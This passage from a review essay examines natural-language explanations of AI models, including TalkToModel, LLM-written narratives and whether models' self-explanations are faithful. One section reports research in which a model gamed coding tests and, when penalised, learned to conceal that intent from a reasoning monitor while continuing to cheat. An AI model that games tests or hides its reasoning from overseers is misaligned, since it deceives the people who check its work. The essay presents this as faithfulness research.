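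Cambria and colleagues come close to this problem only when they discuss simpler models that imitate a black box, which they say should have high fidelity. They do not ask whether the sentences shown to the user are true of the original model. Miller's point makes this omission more serious, because although relevance is a good way to choose among true causes, readers who favor relevant explanations can also give a false one high ratings.

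The survey's imagined conversation contains a useful test case. The user asks why the system ignored the word "senior" in a job title, and the system answers that the word is "too general". The user asks what that means to a data scientist, and the system replies that the word's TF-IDF score, calculated from the training data, is far from the other terms' scores. When the user claims to be the system's developer, the system gives another reason, that "senior" is on the list of stopwords.

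TF-IDF measures how distinctive a word is for a document. In a common version,

TF-IDF = (occurrences of the word in the document) × log(N/n),

where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose that "senior" appears in 200,000 of a million advertisements and "architect" in 2,000. With natural logarithms, one occurrence of "senior" scores about 1.6 and one of "architect" about 6.2. A stopword list works more bluntly. It names words that the software deletes before the model sees the text.

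The two answers could describe different steps in the same causal chain. Someone may have built the list from the scores, adding every word that scored below some threshold. The low score would then have put "senior" on the list, which would have led to its removal from the title. In that case the system told each listener about the step that suited them, which is the tailoring the survey recommends.

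But the survey does not explain where the list came from. Programmers often use a ready-made list, and then the score would have had no effect. It is also possible that the software removes words in two separate ways, by list and by score. An experimenter could tell these cases apart by changing one thing at a time:

| How the system works | Take "senior" off the list | Raise its score |
|---|---|---|
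| The scores determine the list | The word can affect the result | The word can affect the result after someone rebuilds the list |
| The list is ready-made and the scores play no part | The word can affect the result | No change |
| The list and a score threshold each remove words | No change | No change |

With a ready-made list, the data scientist would have received a true statement about the score but a false explanation of the decision. They might then collect new training data to change the score, which would have no effect on the decision. A user study could easily miss the mistake, because the answer is relevant and has the right level of detail.

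The system ends the conversation by warning that "experienced", a word similar to "senior", is not on the list. This does not settle the matter either, since a person compiling a list could have forgotten the word, and an automatic rule could have kept it because it was rarer.

### Language models' accounts of themselves

An LLM could write any of these answers about "senior" fluently, whether or not it was true. This risk is easier to control when the LLM only puts another system's explanation into words, because a researcher can compare the text with its source. *Generating trustworthy explanations with a language model enriched by fuzzy rule-based systems* describes a test of this kind in medicine. It reports significant differences in hallucinations (invented content) between the set-ups examined, and treats them as a hint of good faithfulness. Such a test checks only whether the text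 matches the raw explanation, which could still be wrong about the model.

When an LLM explains its own answer, there may be no separate raw explanation to compare. Researchers can still change a suspected cause and see whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to choose "(A)" on new questions, but their step-by-step reasons hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Kumar and Talukdar used similar logic when they swapped the arguments given to a classifier, but they changed the explanation and checked whether the answer changed.

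The models that Turpin and colleagues tested are long out of date, but later models have shown a similar problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks, where it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The cheating was often explicit in its written reasoning, so a second model could detect it there. The researchers then penalised the first model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model learned to keep the intention out of its reasoning and went on cheating. Someone who read only the reasoning could easily have concluded that the model was behaving better. The researchers therefore advise against putting strong training pressure directly on a model's written reasoning.

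## What did the survey leave open, and how has later work used it?

The only topic Cambria and colleagues name for future work is explanation within human-machine teams. The explainer would be a member of the team rather than a tool. It would take part in every step of a decision, predict changes in its surroundings and act on them. They cite a 2021 study by Paleja and colleagues as an example of research on such teams.

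Cambria et al. mention several other gaps. Researchers neglected presentation, partly because existing software makes charts easy to produce. Most studies did not specify an audience. Dialogue systems had existed for about fifty years, but XAI researchers hardly used them. Researchers also tended to list important features without saying which question the list answered. Surveys went out of date quickly. By Vilone and Longo's count, researchers proposed more than four times as many methods in 2016–2020 as in the previous five years.

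### A survey that readers could extend

Cambria and colleagues offered the ranking tool as a remedy for the last problem. They recorded each paper's features as symbols instead of describing them in prose, partly to make new papers quick to add. They linked to an online form where anyone could weight the criteria, and to a GitHub repository with instructions. They promised to add to the repository periodically and said that readers could add papers and change the criteria. They did not say who would check readers' entries.

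Matejová and Paralič (2025) continue work on the same problem in *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods*. They first filter out methods that do not fit the user's requirements, then rank the rest by measured results, combining the rankings from ten procedures. Their catalogue records the type of data each method accepts, which the survey's table does not.

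In their first example, people rated explanations of hate-speech classifications on a seven-point scale. The framework ranked LIME first, and it stayed first in 98.5% of tests that varied the weights. But LIME and its closest rival, SHAP, had almost identical ratings, such as 5.41 and 5.39 for usefulness. Varying the weights cannot show whether a different group of raters would have reversed the order.

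### TalkToModel

The best-developed answer to the shortage of dialogue systems appeared in July 2022, the month the survey's revised manuscript was submitted. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that answers questions about any classifier that works on tables of data. A journal version followed in 2023.

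Suppose a user asks how a diabetes model's predictions for patients over 30 would change if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. The system answers in three steps:

1. A language model translates the question into commands from a fixed set. These select the patients over 30, raise their BMI by 10 and request predictions.
2. The program runs the commands on the data and the classifier.
3. It inserts the results into prewritten sentences, which report that the share of these patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

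Another command retrieves the user's last selection, so a follow-up question can refer to "that group". The language model translates questions into commands but does not write the answers. This prevents it from inventing results, but if it misreads a question, the user can get a true answer to something they did not ask. Slack and colleagues trained it on 20,000 to 40,000 automatically generated question-and-command pairs for each dataset. On three sets of test questions, the best version produced exactly the right commands 64% to 77% of the time. When the right commands formed a combination missing from the training data, it succeeded only 24% to 51% of the time.

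TalkToModel also tries to choose a faithful explanation. When a user asks which features matter, it compares four settings of LIME with a version of SHAP, which estimates how far each feature pushed a prediction up or down. It adds random noise to the features that each candidate ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves:

Fudge(f, x, m) = (1/N) × Σ |f(x) − f(x + ε_n ⊙ m)|

Here f is the model, x is the case and ε_n is the noise in trial n. The mask m contains a 1 for each feature to disturb and a 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. The sum runs over N = 10,000 trials. TalkToModel calculates this score for the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to half the features, and adds the scores. For the diabetes data, which has eight features, it adds four scores. Disturbing the features that matter should change the prediction most, so TalkToModel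 picks whichever of the five candidates has the highest total, though all five could be poor.

Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel with 45 healthcare workers and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each person answered five questions with TalkToModel and five similar ones with a popular point-and-click dashboard.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, healthcare workers | 74.7% | 86.2% |
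| Questions answered, professionals | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Accuracy on answered questions, healthcare workers | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Accuracy on answered questions, professionals | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question, everyone | 158.8 s | 76.3 s |

Among the healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future. Only 54% of the professionals agreed, and one wrote that they would almost always rather look at the data themselves.

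The study's questions had definite answers, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient's prediction. The study therefore shows that people could find facts about a model faster and more accurately through conversation than with the dashboard. Nearly half of the dashboard errors came from two questions that took several steps to answer there, so much of the advantage was easier navigation. Participants did not have to decide whether to follow the model's advice. He and colleagues found that conversation led people to accept wrong answers when making that kind of decision.

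### Feature scores as stories

Other researchers have replaced the prewritten sentences with text from LLMs. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI With Large Language Models* introduces XAIstories, which turns SHAP scores or counterfactuals into short narratives. By November 2025, there were enough such systems for Silvestri, Vineis and colleagues to review them as a field in *A Survey on Explainable AI Narratives based on Large Language Models*, which also classifies ways of evaluating the narratives. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025), a broader survey, associates such narratives with "trust-inducing interpretability", which is a doubtful aim unless the narratives are accurate.

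In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) argue that most systems still produce descriptions, which list features in order of importance. They want narratives that connect the features and explain why the model made its prediction. They propose seven measures to distinguish narratives from descriptions automatically.

Most of these use perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Cedro and Martens calculate it after each added sentence and fit the curve y(x) = A·r^x + C, where x is the number of sentences. A lower r means the text becomes predictable sooner, as it should when each sentence builds on the last. Repetition also lowers r, so they divide r by the square of another quantity, such as the share of words that are verbs. The table gives their scores for a narrative and a description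 of the same credit decision.

| What the measure combines | Better score | Narrative | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative rise in perplexity after shuffling the sentences | Higher | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Variety of word pairs, squared, divided by the logarithm of perplexity | Higher | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| r and variety of word pairs | Lower | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| r and connectives | Lower | 16.55 | 25.10 |
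| r and cause-effect phrases | Lower | 222.57 | Undefined (no such phrases) |
| r and variety of words | Lower | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| r and verbs | Lower | 13.87 | 17.58 |

They then compared TalkToModel, XAIstories and Explingo, which gives handwritten sample explanations to an LLM. They added four variants, including two that explicitly prompted the LLM for narratives. Every method used the same SHAP scores to explain 30 predictions from each of six datasets. GPT-4.1 wrote the LLM-based explanations.

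XAIstories and its variant had the best average ranks, and TalkToModel and the original Explingo had the worst. Asking for a narrative helped Explingo but made little difference to XAIstories, whose prompt already asked for one.

The gap between templates and LLMs is less clear than these ranks suggest. TalkToModel and the original Explingo put each explanation in a single sentence, so six of the seven measures do not apply to them, and Cedro and Martens ranked them joint last on those six. Cedro and Martens also tested a variant of TalkToModel that splits the template into several sentences, which allows a fairer comparison. XAIstories did significantly better than this variant on only one measure, although a test with six datasets can easily miss real differences. The variant did better than XAIstories on four of the six datasets on the measure that uses connectives.

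Cedro and Martens also wrote a meaningless paragraph ("the outcome is what it is") to show that it could score well on older measures of text quality. In their published figures, that paragraph scores 0.31 on the second measure in the table, the same as the real narrative, so at least one of the new measures can also fail to distinguish meaningless text from a real narrative.

None of the seven measures tests whether the text is true. In one example, the model rated a loan applicant a good credit risk, but the Explingo variant that asked for narratives, one of the three strongest methods, explained why the model had rated the applicant a higher risk. It also wrote that the applicant's age had lowered the risk and renting had raised it, although the SHAP scores for both were in the same direction. The XAIstories variant got the prediction right but suggested, without support from the SHAP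 scores, that it might reflect a trend in which "responsible young renters can still be reliable borrowers".

The template was not much clearer. The amount of credit had pushed the model towards a bad rating, but this appeared in the template as "a positive influence on the prediction", which most readers would take as favourable to the applicant.

These errors show a problem with asking an LLM for narratives. A feature score gives the size and direction of an effect but no reason for it, as Cambria and colleagues had noted about feature importance. An LLM asked to explain the effect has to get the reason from somewhere else, and may make one up. Cedro and Martens acknowledge relying on automated measures instead of large-scale human assessment, and propose user studies of comprehension and decision accuracy.

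### How much of the imagined conversation now exists

Software can now answer most of the types of questions in the survey's imagined conversation. TalkToModel can identify the most important feature, predict the effect of changing an input and find a change that would reverse a prediction. Slack and colleagues found that its commands covered 30 of 31 typical questions that another team had drawn from interviews with AI product designers. But TalkToModel handles only tabular data, so it could not explain the classification of job advertisements.

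TalkToModel can query the classifier and its data, but not the whole system. It has no command for inspecting earlier processing steps, such as the stopword list that removed "senior". An AI agent that can read code and run experiments could probably find such a list today, but someone would still have to test whether the agent's account of the list's effect was correct.

An LLM can easily adapt to a user who states their role, as in the imagined conversation, because it can rewrite an explanation for a data scientist on request. Cambria and colleagues also wanted the system to identify what the user knows. TalkToModel uses the same templates for everyone, and Cedro and Martens gave their LLMs information about the data and the prediction but not about the reader.

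The imagined system also warns the user, without being asked, that "experienced" is missing from the stopword list. TalkToModel can find similar problems, such as a group of 53 patients for whom the diabetes model was wrong 62.3% of the time, but only after the user asks about errors.

### Citations and a follow-up survey

In May 2026, the University of Milano-Bicocca's repository listed 125 Scopus citations and 96 Web of Science citations for the survey by Cambria and colleagues. The citations show that researchers know the survey, but we can't tell from the totals whether they use its roadmap or its tool.

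Cedro and Martens cite the survey once, in passing, for the statement that researchers have developed methods for turning technical explanations into natural language. They do not adopt its roadmap, use its ranking tool or dispute any of its claims. The survey may have influenced their background section slightly beyond that one citation, because two of the sources they cite on templates also appear in the survey's passage on them.

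Four of the survey's five authors, joined by Andrea Seveso, returned to the subject in *XAI meets LLMs* (Cambria, Malandri and colleagues, 2024). They narrowed 1,030 papers to 233 and then to 35, reporting counts that the first survey had omitted. They also included preprints, which makes sense because research in this field moves faster than journals publish it.

Both surveys found "only a handful" of relevant works, but on different topics. The first covered natural language in explanations of any model, while the second covered explanations of systems built on LLMs. Both also call for explanations that people without technical training can follow. By 2024 an LLM could write such an explanation in seconds, but few researchers had worked on explaining LLMs themselves.
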